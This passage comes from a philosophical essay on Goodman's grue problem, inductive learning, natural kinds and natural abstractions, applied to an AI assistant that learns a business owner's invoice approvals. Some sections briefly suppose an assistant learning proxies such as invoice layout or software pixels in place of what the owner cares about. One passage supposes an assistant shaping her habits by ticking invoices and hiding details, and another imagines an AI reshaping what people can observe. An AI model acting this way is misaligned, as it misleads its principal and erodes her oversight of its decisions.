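"Consented" is incomplete without saying what the person consented to and for what purpose. A user who lets an assistant share her location with a map service probably hasn't consented to an insurer seeing where she drives. A log that contains only "location: allowed" fits both a broad consent and a narrow one, and people often talk about both, so entrenchment doesn't favor either. Entrenchment rules out rules that nobody would hold, but it usually can't settle the disagreements people actually have.

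### Whether habit justifies anything

One objection is that entrenchment only reflects habit. If people had always used "grue" instead of "green", the same test would favor "grue". The past success of "green" doesn't answer this objection, because "grue" fits all the emeralds observed so far equally well.

Goodman accepted much of this. He thought people's categories are right because they have become entrenched, and denied the reverse. This fits his general view of justification, in which people defend a rule by the inferences it allows and an inference by the rules it follows. When the two conflict, they change whichever they are more willing to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* credits him with describing this technique, later called reflective equilibrium. Anyone who thinks that green is a real feature of stones and that grue is not will find his account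 of categories unsatisfying.

Approvals allow a better reply, because the owner's decisions depend on how she classifies invoices, whereas the color of emeralds doesn't depend on how people classify stones. If she has always asked who did the work, she will probably ask it again, so her habit is evidence about what causes her judgments. This is still induction, but it relies only on the stability of people's habits. The reply requires the category to be entrenched among the people judging, whatever the learner is used to. It also supports only predictions of what those people will approve, and their habits may be bad.

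### Learning what kind of rule to expect

Goodman illustrated overhypotheses with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. A single marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of its bag, but because each emptied bag held only one color, it is good evidence that the rest are black.

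Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire such a belief by ordinary Bayesian updating. Their model learns at two levels at once. At the lower level it estimates the mix of colors in each bag. At the higher level it estimates two numbers that describe the stack: β, the overall share of black marbles, and α, which is small if each bag tends to be a single color and large if every bag resembles the overall mix. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next marble is black is:

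(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

Suppose half the earlier bags were all black and half were all white, and the learner has settled on α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. After one black marble is drawn from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is about 95 percent. If the earlier bags were each mixed, with about a quarter of the marbles black, the learner might settle on α = 10 and β = 0.25, and the probability after the same draw would be only 32 percent. A model that fixes α and β in advance would learn nothing about the new bag from the old ones.

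People reason in much the same way. In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and others, participants imagined meeting one member of a tribe on an island, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that skin color is uniform within a tribe and weight is not. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes, with uniform skin color in each tribe and obesity rates between 10 and 40 percent. The model also generalized more strongly about skin color than about obesity.

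This kind of learning might have helped with the participant in Wu and colleagues' permissions study who shared data freely in some domains but not in others. A learner that had already learned that other people's decisions are fairly uniform within a domain but vary between domains would have been slower to apply this participant's travel decisions to finance.

Overhypotheses need a prior too, which threatens an infinite regress. Kemp and colleagues fix the highest level in advance, and suggest that modelers should ideally keep adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be innate. Their model also starts with a list of features, such as color. If that list contained "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", the model would learn just as confidently from bags opened before time t that each bag is uniformly grue or uniformly bleen. So hierarchical learning explains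 how a learner finds out which of its categories to extend, but not how it came to have sensible categories.

### The size principle

Sometimes the examples themselves favor one rule over another that fits equally well. Suppose that a narrow rule covers 10 cases and a broad rule covers those 10 and 90 others. Someone who knows the rule picks three examples at random from the cases it covers, allowing repeats, and all three are among the 10. The probability of getting those particular examples is:

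- under the narrow rule, (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000
- under the broad rule, (1/100)³, or 1 in 1,000,000

The evidence therefore favors the narrow rule by 1,000 to 1. Even if the learner initially thought the broad rule 50 times as likely, the narrow rule ends up 20 times as likely. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths named this the size principle in 2001. If the broad rule were correct, it would be a suspicious coincidence for the examples to keep falling within the narrow one.

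The principle helps explain how children learn words from so few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested it in three experiments with adults and children. People who saw three Dalmatians and heard each one called a "fep" applied the word only to other Dalmatians, since three Dalmatians in a row would be odd if "fep" meant "dog". Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) later found that people drew this narrow conclusion only when they saw the examples together, and attributed the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. Lewis and Frank (2018) found that the timing made no difference but the order of the trials did. The effect seems to be real, though people are probably doing something messier than the calculation above.

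The calculation assumes that someone drew the examples from the cases the rule covers. If cases instead turn up independently of the rule and a person judges each one, both rules predict the judgments with certainty, and the broad rule remains ahead by 50 to 1.

Permission logs are usually of the second kind. The owner approved 200 invoices as they arrived, rather than choosing them to illustrate her rule. Suppose the assistant compares "pay for work done, into any account the supplier owns" with "pay for work done, but only into the supplier's original account", and the first rule covers twice as many cases. If it wrongly treats her approvals as examples drawn from her rule, they will favor the narrower rule by 2^200 to 1, and it will be practically certain that she would refuse every changed account. But no changed account ever came up, so the log is no evidence either way. The size principle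 would apply if she had picked three typical payments to show the assistant what it could do alone.

### Rules against acting and rules against allowing

Many moral rules forbid people to do something but don't require them to stop it from happening. A rule against breaking promises, for example, doesn't tell anyone to prevent other people from breaking theirs. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, with Kumar and other colleagues, argues in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people could learn this distinction through the size principle, though some theorists think it is innate. The cases in which someone causes an outcome are a subset of the cases in which someone causes or allows it, so a child who hears only about violations in which someone caused the outcome has reason to prefer the narrower rule.

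The psychology blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example involved someone whose action caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to similar actions but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They included such failures only if the examples had included some.

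The size principle doesn't explain very well why a single example was enough to produce the narrow reading. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases, one example favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants probably expected the rule to be about actions before they saw any examples. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis, which people form because most of the rules they learn are about actions.

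Three studies tested this. In the first, participants learned either three rules that prohibited only producing an outcome or three that also prohibited allowing it. Those who learned the second kind were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing as well. The second study found that learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, participants read about laws that punish only intentional acts or laws that also punish accidents, and those who read the second kind were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. A few minutes of training can evidently shift what people expect a rule to cover. That fits the view that people learn this expectation in the first place, but an innate expectation could be adjustable too.

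This helps a system that learns from approvals work out which hypotheses people have in mind, but it can also mislead. The owner has refused to pay bills that she had already paid. Suppose a supplier now tries to collect a second payment for the same job by direct debit, and the assistant could stop it. If the assistant has learned only "do not pay twice", it will let the payment go through.

*Learning social rules* raises this type of objection to Nichols's account. Reading a rule narrowly makes sense if the rule is arbitrary, but people can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose. The owner doesn't want to lose money to double billing, so she would want the debit stopped. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, adds that many ordinary wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten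 birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain the rules against these too.

### Categories that exclude people

People have used some of the best-entrenched categories to exclude other people. For most of the history of elections, "man" was the established category for deciding who could vote, and a system trained on an electoral registrar's decisions from 1850 would have extended it with confidence. "Consented" has a similar past in English law, which long held that a woman consented to sex with her husband by marrying him. The House of Lords abandoned that doctrine only in 1991.

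The size principle can make this worse. If all the known examples come from one group, a rational learner will suspect that the rule applies only to that group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested this with 480 adults, who read about an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group and learned that each was breaking a rule, then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

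| Violators' group as a share of the island | Odds for a one-group rule from the size principle alone | Participants who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

The smaller the group, the more often participants thought the rule applied only to it, as the principle predicts. This suggests that people can acquire exclusive rules without any tribal instinct. Participants were also far more inclusive than the odds imply. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may have a bias toward inclusive rules, though some participants may have doubted that the examples were a random sample. In a second study with 120 children, those aged seven and eight used the group sizes, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone.

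An inclusive bias is encouraging, but it is weak protection against a record full of explicit exclusions. People have usually corrected such exclusions by criticizing one entrenched category using another. *Learning social rules* points out that it is hard to think of any purpose for voting rights that applies to men and not women, and that a purpose invented for the occasion could just as easily separate people with odd birthdays from people with even ones. May describes how many Americans changed their minds about gay people after a child, friend or colleague came out, because they could not respect that person's relationship while condemning others like it. He doubts that this was statistical learning from examples of rules, and he seems right. "Person", "family" and "harm" were as well entrenched as the categories that people gave up, so a count of past uses could not have predicted which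 categories people would keep. A learner that relies only on that count will reproduce the exclusions of the period its record comes from.

### Cases that have no category yet

Suppose the assistant asks to imitate its owner's voice to pass her bank's phone security check. "Voice cloning" has little history as a category, but it could inherit entrenchment from two older categories that support different answers. People routinely let others sign documents and place orders on their behalf, and they routinely object to being impersonated. Both categories apply here, so inheritance provides plausible ways to see the case but doesn't decide between them.

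People often handle such gaps with a default, which Nichols and Gaus call a closure principle in *Unspoken Rules*. One closure principle allows whatever the rules don't forbid, and the other forbids whatever they don't permit. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) found that people who learned prohibitions tended to assume everything else was allowed, while those who learned permissions tended to assume everything else was forbidden.

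An owner who gives her assistant a list of forbidden actions may therefore expect it to use its initiative, while one who gives it a list of permitted actions may expect it to ask about anything else. Neither default follows clearly from a log of 200 approvals and 20 refusals. A default is also only a way of acting when nobody has considered the question. If the owner has never thought about voice cloning, she might reject any verdict the assistant derives from the form of her instructions as soon as she hears about it.

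### What a model can inherit from text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and in much of that writing people extend their categories to new cases. Doctors write about which patients will recover, and columnists write about which politicians have broken their promises. To predict such text well, a model has to extend the same categories, so it very likely favors many of the categories that are entrenched among people. This would give it a much better starting point than equal weights on every possible rule.

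The inheritance is imperfect, partly because words are only a rough guide to classes. "Grue" is also the name of a monster in the computer game *Zork*, and writing about the monster does not entrench Goodman's predicate. People also write more about unusual things than about their daily routines. A bookkeeper may check who did the work on every invoice for 30 years without ever writing about this habit.

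Text also mixes judgments from different communities and periods. It includes judgments about consent from both before and after 1991, and a model has to infer which ones the people it serves would accept. The owner's habits, such as always paying one-person businesses first, may appear only in her log.

May suggests that Nichols's account could help engineers build moral competence into AI, and that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules from the kind of evidence children get, this might count against it. A language model's success would be harder to interpret, since it is trained on far more text than any child encounters, including much moral philosophy.

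A model can also learn people's words without using the same categories to make decisions. It may discuss what the firm owes just as a bookkeeper would. But if developers then train it on the 220 decisions, in which an invoice's layout predicts the answer as well as the debt does, it may learn to approve invoices by their layout. Developers could not detect this from how well it uses the word "owed", because the model would have the entrenched category but not use it to approve invoices.

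## Natural kinds as a test of which categories to extend

Entrenchment depends on how people have used a category in the past. The rival answer to Goodman is that some categories support prediction because of how the world is, whether or not anyone has used them. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that the next piece will, because all copper has the same atomic structure, which lets electrons move through it. But one man's being a third son is no evidence that the man in the next chair is one too, because they share no structure that would make it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions.

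The owner's approvals could have a structure that supports prediction, even though "what the owner approves of" depends on one person's interests and so seems to fail this definition. Her interests are also part of the world, and an assistant has to study them from outside, as a chemist studies copper. Whether her approvals have such a structure depends on what makes a category natural, and philosophers disagree about that.

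### Inborn and revised similarity

W. V. Quine argued in a 1969 essay that induction starts from an inborn sense of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a sense, every sight would be equally like every other, and the animal could never form a habit. Quine thought that natural selection explains why this sense fits the world reasonably well, because noticing that green things resemble each other helped our ancestors.

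This can't be a complete answer to Goodman, because until time t a creature that expected things to be grue would survive just as well.

In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine also describes how people gradually move from an "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" to standards that depend on scientific theory. Whales look like fish, for example, but biologists group them with bats and horses because shared ancestry is a better guide than shape to whether an animal has lungs, warm blood and milk.

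When a learner predicts approvals, people's sense of similarity is part of what it has to predict, whereas for emeralds and whales it is only a means of getting the right answer. Many people feel uneasy about kicking a robot dog but not a vacuum cleaner, though the two machines have far more in common with each other than either has with a dog. A learner that used an engineer's categories would get this reaction wrong, though it might do better at predicting what people would say after thinking about it.

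### Lewis's degrees of naturalness

The philosopher David Lewis located naturalness in the world rather than in the mind. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) treats a property as a class of things, so that being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones. Because any class counts, however miscellaneous, any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. This is as true of an honest invoice and a fraudulent one as it is of two identical coins. If all properties were equal, sharing one would be no reason to expect things to share another. So Lewis adds an objective distinction between most properties, including grue, and the few natural ones that account for real resemblances and causal powers.

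Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis would consider "negatively charged" much more natural than "negatively charged or part of a spoon", an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. This would answer Goodman's complaint that any rule is short in some language, because only one vocabulary would count, and the world would determine that vocabulary. Lewis also uses naturalness to settle questions of meaning. Among interpretations that fit a speaker's usage equally well, he prefers the one that assigns more natural meanings, so "plus" means addition and not Kripke's quus.

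Nobody has the complete vocabulary that Lewis's measure requires, though physics is the obvious place to look for it. A definition of "owed" in terms of mass and charge would be very long, because it would have to describe people, firms and agreements. A definition of "progus" would be longer still, so the measure counts against the reversing rule. But the definition of the format-and-amount rule is almost certainly shorter than that of "owed", because the rule is mostly about marks on a page. A learner that preferred the most natural rule by this measure would choose the proxy over the rule the owner cares about.

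### Clusters with a mechanism

Many useful categories have no strict definition. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, but an animal can lack any one of these and still be a tiger. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, argues that such a category can be natural if its typical properties occur together for a reason. Either some of them make the others more likely, or an underlying mechanism maintains them all, as inheritance does for tigers. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. The cluster and its mechanism together define the kind, and researchers have to find out which properties belong to the kind. Such kinds normally have borderline cases, and a definition that removed them would misdescribe the kind.

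Boyd's account is more useful for invoices than Lewis's. Genuine invoices from an established supplier tend to have the usual format, a plausible amount and a familiar account, and to be for work that was actually done. These features occur together because a business that wants more orders does the work, and because it has no reason to change its template or its bank every month. This explanation also shows when they will stop occurring together, since a thief can quickly copy the format without having done the work. An assistant that understands why the format and honest work usually coincide has a reason to distrust the format-and-amount rule when someone other than the supplier might have sent the invoice. Entrenchment provided no such reason, because both rules used familiar categories.

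The assistant would have to bring this understanding with it, because a log of 220 decisions contains nothing about how thieves work.

### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of this type, made up of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. In moderation these tend to support one another, and mutual respect, education and democratic politics help keep them in balance. If he is right, "good" works somewhat like "water". People used "water" successfully for thousands of years without knowing what water was made of, and while holding some false beliefs about it. According to Boyd, a word refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind.

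The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagine a Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" to praise and recommend things, as we do, but different properties regulate their use of the word. Boyd's theory seems to imply that the two peoples are talking about different things. But if a visitor from Earth calls an act good and a local denies it, they seem to disagree, which they couldn't do if that were true. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* replies that critics tend to overlook the epistemic part of Boyd's theory, which requires more than a causal link between a word and a property.

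Even if Boyd is right, a learner could know what is good without knowing what people approve of. In 1800, a learner that predicted approval from what is good would have been wrong about the crowd at a bear-baiting, though it might have predicted their grandchildren's judgments more accurately.

### Whether it would have been grue anyway

Some philosophers try to explain what is wrong with grue without ranking properties by naturalness. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters would be wrong to conclude that all lobsters are red, because those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. In 1975 Frank Jackson suggested that grue fails for a similar reason. An examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because unexamined grue things are blue. On this independence account, people can extend a property from a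 sample only if the things in the sample would have had it anyway.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, developed a version of this idea and tested it in simulations. They drew random samples of 100 from 10,000 objects and compared how common a property was in the sample and among all the objects. For an ordinary property, which objects have whether or not they are sampled, the average error stayed below four percentage points however common the property was. They then tried a property like grue, which belongs to sampled objects that have the ordinary property and unsampled objects that lack it. If all 10,000 objects are green, every sampled object has this property and none of the other 9,900 do, so the estimate is wrong by 99 points.

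A grue speaker might insist that grueness, not greenness, would have stayed the same. Thorn and Schurz reply that this is a factual mistake. Whether a stone is green depends only on the stone, and examining it doesn't change its color.

The ordinary property did not even have to be natural. Thorn and Schurz chose its members at random, and the estimates were still good. When they simulated objects that form natural clusters, categories based on the clusters did slightly better than arbitrary slices, but the advantage faded as samples grew. However, these are all estimates of how common a property is. If 30 percent of a sample belongs to a random class, about 30 percent of the rest probably does too, but nobody can tell which ones. An assistant needs to know whether the owner would approve a particular invoice, not just how often she approves invoices.

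The independence account rejects "progus", but only if its test compares whole samples, as Thorn and Schurz's version does. Suppose a supplier has sent the owner 12 invoices for real work, all with the same account. If one of them had never reached her, it would still be progus, because the other 11 would have put its account in the log. If none of the 12 had reached her, the account would not be in the log, and none of them would be progus. All 12 would still be proper, because whether an invoice is proper doesn't depend on the log.

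The definition of "progus" could get around the test by listing the actual account numbers instead of saying "in the record", because whether an account is on that list does not depend on what its owner has seen. Thorn and Schurz discuss a similar trick that uses the exact masses of the sampled objects, and they add another rule to block it. Roughly, a property does not extend if the evidence for it depends on some other property, such as being on the list, that is known to be more common or less common outside the sample than in it.

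This extra rule makes some generalizations depend on background information. Thorn and Schurz apply it to a device that takes any whole number up to a million and returns 0 or 1. In a random sample of 1,000 inputs, the outputs all fit some function f, but they also fit a function that agrees with f on those inputs and disagrees with it on all others. They conclude that neither function extends to new inputs without background information about which functions the device is likely to compute. To an assistant, an owner who answers yes or no to invoices is very much like this device. So under the independence account, the assistant still needs a prior about what owners care about.

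The account also requires a random sample, and the owner's log, which contains no new accounts, is more like a sample of cooked lobsters.

### A planet with green and blue suns

Stuart Armstrong has a thought experiment in which grue is a sensible category. A planet has several small green suns, at least one of which is always visible, and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds there always look green and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds are "grue," meaning that they look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up. The word is useful to the inhabitants because grue things behave regularly. They can even recognize diamonds as grue by their unusual hardness, without knowing the time or seeing a color.

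On a planet where grue is a useful category, "bleen", which swaps grue's colors, would be as silly as grue is on Earth. Bleen would be the useful category on another planet with a large green sun and many small blue ones.

Armstrong's other example, energy, shows that the look of a definition is a poor guide to whether a category is natural. A philosopher might define a quantity as a weighted sum of an object's speed squared, the inverse of its distance from the center of the Earth, its temperature and some complicated terms for its composition. This sounds much more artificial than grue, but the quantity is energy, one of the most useful in physics. A version that used the inverse cube of the distance would be useless, except in a universe with five spatial dimensions.

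Lewis held that a property is natural or unnatural once and for all, "not relative to one or another world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*). These examples seem to conflict with his view, though the conflict is smaller for the suns than it first appears. The inhabitants use "grue" for what people on Earth call white, the tendency to reflect both green and blue light. That property is the same on both planets, but the light differs, and so does what people can easily observe and predict with it.

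Armstrong suggests that green seems natural on Earth because people can see an object's color without knowing the time, which is much the same reason Swinburne gave. He also points out that a powerful AI could change this by hiding objects in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing bleen detectors everywhere. People would then find it easy to learn that something was currently bleen and hard to learn that it was blue. A definition of "natural" based on what is easy to observe would then favor bleen.

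A less dramatic version could happen in the owner's office. Suppose the assistant starts putting a tick beside every invoice that resembles earlier ones and hides the details behind a menu. The owner gets used to approving whatever has a tick. After a year, "has a tick" predicts her approvals better than "is for work done" because of how the assistant presented the invoices.

People also build categories deliberately. A credit score is a weighted sum of a person's debts and payments, and it predicts whether they can rent an apartment partly because landlords look at it. Goodman preferred the term "relevant kinds" to "natural kinds" for reasons like this. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, agrees with him that "natural" is a poor word for musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery. It is also a poor word for invoices, promises and consent.

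### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. First, most details of a physical system make no difference far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. Third, these summaries are mostly the concepts people use every day. For example, people can judge whether a table will fit through a door from its width and height, without knowing the positions of its atoms, and a robot that moved furniture would probably learn to represent width and height too.

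Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell make this precise with the idea of a natural latent. A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe but infers in order to explain what it does observe. A latent Λ is natural for a set of observations X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the observations carry no further information about one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
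- **Redundancy:** a learner can leave out any one observation and still work out Λ from the rest.

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and records the results in ten batches of 100. The coin's bias is a natural latent for the batches because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from another, and because any nine batches are enough to estimate the bias, usually to within about three percentage points.

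Other latents fail one condition or the other. "Whether the coin favors heads" is easy to work out from nine batches, but it doesn't mediate, because each batch still carries information about how strongly the coin favors heads. "The bias and the result of the first flip" mediates but isn't redundant, because nobody can recover the first flip from the other nine batches.

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved that natural latents translate between learners. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about the observations but explain them with different latents. If the first learner's latent is redundant and the second's mediates, then the second determines the first. In the exact case, the observations are independent given the second latent. The first latent doesn't depend on any particular observation, because the learner can recover it from the others. A function of independent observations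 that depends on none of them can't vary, so the second latent fixes the first's value. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do.

The theorem assumes that the learners agree in their predictions. A learner that expects green emeralds after time t and one that expects blue ones disagree, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and can't determine which is right. It helps with translation between vocabularies, which is a different problem from Goodman's. The wider hypothesis is also far from established. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued in a 2023 critique that the theorems of the time didn't support several of its main claims and that there was little experimental evidence for it.

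### Is approval a natural latent?

"What people approve of" would arguably qualify as a natural kind. If we asked a thousand people whether a shopkeeper may keep money that a customer overpaid by mistake, and whether a nurse may read a neighbor's medical file out of curiosity, we could learn the common standard from the answers of any 999 of them. The same standard appears in novels, court judgments and advice columns. It would be hard for a learner to predict what people say and do without learning this standard.

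Mediation is harder to achieve. Even if a learner knows the common standard, one woman's answers still carry information about her sister's and about those of other members of her church. The learner could add facts about these families and churches to the latent until one person's answers reveal nothing more about another's. But the latent would then be harder to recover without those people's answers, so each addition that improves mediation tends to weaken redundancy. A personal habit, such as the owner's practice of paying one-person businesses first, isn't part of what people have in common.

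The observations could instead be the owner's decisions. Her concern for work done is then fairly redundant, since an assistant could infer it as well from 219 decisions as from 220. But her attitude to changed accounts did not affect any decision in the log, so a latent for the log need not include it. A summary can therefore be natural for the cases people have judged and still omit something that matters in the next case.

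A system that learns from ratings may also learn a similar concept instead of approval, such as "what people say they approve of" or "what gets a thumbs-up", since these leave just as many traces in the data. Some philosophers think that evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that their instances share no pattern that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. If they are right, a learner might have no compact summary to find. The broad, shared part of human approval is probably close enough to a natural latent for a capable learner to pick it up. There is much less reason to expect a learner to pick up one person's particular standards, or what people would approve of in cases unlike any they have judged.

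### Features that predict but mean nothing to people

Image-recognition networks can agree with one another but not with people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a network that labeled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence, after the image was changed in a way humans cannot see. It also describes a man who wore glasses with a specially printed pattern, which led a face-recognition system to identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time.

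A picture that fools one such network often fools others with different designs and training data, and they tend to give it the same wrong label. This is hard to explain if the networks had memorized noise, meaning accidental details of their training pictures, as researchers first assumed. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues trained networks only on altered pictures, with labels that looked wrong to people, and these networks did well on new, ordinary photographs. When they instead removed from the training pictures the features that people can't recognize, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. These features are therefore real regularities that carry over to new cases, which explains why the same picture fools different networks. In Goodman's terms they are projectible, though no human language has words for them.

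This partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because different networks converge on similar features, and partly counts against it, because some of those features are not human concepts. There is also plenty of overlap with human concepts. Buckner cites evidence that networks and monkeys' brains pick out similar features at comparable stages of visual processing. And when researchers showed people meaningless-looking images and asked which labels a computer would give them, people guessed correctly more often than chance.

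Buckner argues that a feature that predicts well may still be an artifact, a product of the way an instrument or a mind processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the sun was, but the flare was not in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else during his stay, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though the aura was not a feature of the forest.

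However, a feature that people can't perceive isn't necessarily an artifact. Many birds have an extra type of color receptor and see patterns in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans. Buckner suggests comparing networks of different designs, since a feature they all detect is less likely to come from one network's quirks. He also suggests intervening on the feature to see what else changes; treating the aura with medicine, for example, would not change the trees.

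The second test suits approvals better, because even a real pattern in the world may have no influence on the person judging. Suppose that most honest suppliers use the same accounting software, which leaves a faint pattern of pixels on every invoice. An approval predictor learns the pattern and uses it to predict the owner's decisions correctly on hundreds of new invoices, including some from suppliers she has never used. A dozen other networks might learn it too. But the owner has never noticed the pixels, and she would still approve a genuine invoice if someone erased them. When an honest supplier switches to different software, the predictor will wrongly predict that she will refuse an invoice that looks ordinary to her.

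## Whether an outsider can learn the pattern in evaluative judgments

With invoices, the assistant can look for better features than a pattern of pixels, such as who did the work. Other judgments are harder to trace to any feature. Suppose the assistant also drafts letters to customers who haven't paid, and the owner rejects the ones she finds cruel. She has rejected a polite reminder to a man whose wife died last week, a joke about a bankrupt customer's new car, and a letter that would have told a customer's employer about his debts. She has approved a blunt legal threat to a large company that always pays late. The rejected letters share no tone, length or sum of money, and she approved the harshest of the four letters.

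Philosophers who call evaluative words shapeless think that all such words are like this. If they are right, a learner that has only descriptions of letters and a record of the owner's verdicts might have no pattern to find.

### McDowell's argument

The idea comes from John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", though Simon Blackburn supplied the label. McDowell's target is the view that calling a letter cruel has two separable parts: the speaker detects some feature that the letter has whatever anyone feels about it, and takes a negative attitude to that feature. His argument goes roughly as follows:

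1. If the two parts always come apart, some non-evaluative feature belongs to all cruel things and to nothing else.
2. An outsider could then learn to detect this feature, and so predict what people will call cruel, without any idea of why they mind cruelty.
3. But nothing guarantees that the feature exists. If two letters are alike in every non-evaluative respect, including their circumstances, they must be equally cruel. This principle, called supervenience, only compares perfect duplicates. It doesn't imply that the many different things people call cruel resemble one another in a way an outsider could describe.
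4. If the feature doesn't exist, an outsider could memorize any number of cruel acts and still not know how to go on to the next one.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes McDowell's conclusion that seeing why the items belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term", which here is "cruel".

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, treats as a prejudice the idea that people who apply a single concept must be following a rule that anyone could follow. Even someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6 relies on sharing other people's sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, since the earlier steps also fit quus-like continuations. If people can do arithmetic without a rule that would compel every possible mind, they can also apply the concept of cruelty without one.

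McDowell accepts that someone can predict how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration or disgust. He doubts only that they could do so without at least trying to make sense of those reactions. An atheist anthropologist can learn what villagers will find blasphemous, but has to work out what they hold sacred and why.

Väyrynen also points out that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness and gives no positive argument that evaluative words are shapeless. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that we don't know whether they are.

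### How the category looks from outside

Väyrynen separates two readings of the thesis. On the weaker reading, no non-evaluative pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel", but there may still be one that a learner could discover by investigation, as chemists discovered what water is made of. On the stronger reading, no such pattern exists, so a learner could not discover one.

If "cruel" is shapeless, someone patient enough could still describe it by listing the cruel acts and joining them with "or", but the result would be a gerrymandered rule. The learner would see the owner's category much as people see "progus", and if it preferred short rules it would choose a different one. For example, "reject letters about individuals" fits all four of her verdicts but is wrong. A learner can usually define a foreign word once and reuse it, as Aaronson's programmer did with multiplication, but that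 would not help here because each new way of being cruel would add another clause to the definition.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) that current systems pursue values through non-evaluative proxies, and that no single proxy works across a wide range of circumstances. One of her examples is an American health-care algorithm that was supposed to find the sickest patients but instead predicted their medical costs. Black patients tended to get the same care only when they were much sicker, so the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have picked out. Chang wants systems to process information about values themselves. Her criticism of proxies seems right, but her proposal doesn't avoid McDowell's problem, because either somebody would have to supply the evaluative facts about each new case or the system would have to extrapolate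 them from old ones.

Väyrynen, writing about metaethics rather than machines, suggests that if evaluative words are shapeless, many other words probably are too. Creatures with very different bodies can be in pain, for instance, and there may be no similarity between them that anyone could state without psychological terms. The same goes for chairs, which include thrones and beanbags. Machines have still learned to use "chair" well, so even if "cruel" is shapeless, that alone is not a reason to think a machine can't learn it.

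### The reply from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a word like "cruel" from a finite number of examples, apply it to new acts, and largely agree with one another. If cruel acts had nothing in common, this agreement would be inexplicable. So cruel acts must share a pattern, and people must have learned it.

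Their chapter also gives an example of how closely moral judgments follow descriptive facts. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and decide it was right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they go back to thinking it was wrong. Each change of mind responds to a fact, as one would expect if the judgments followed a pattern.

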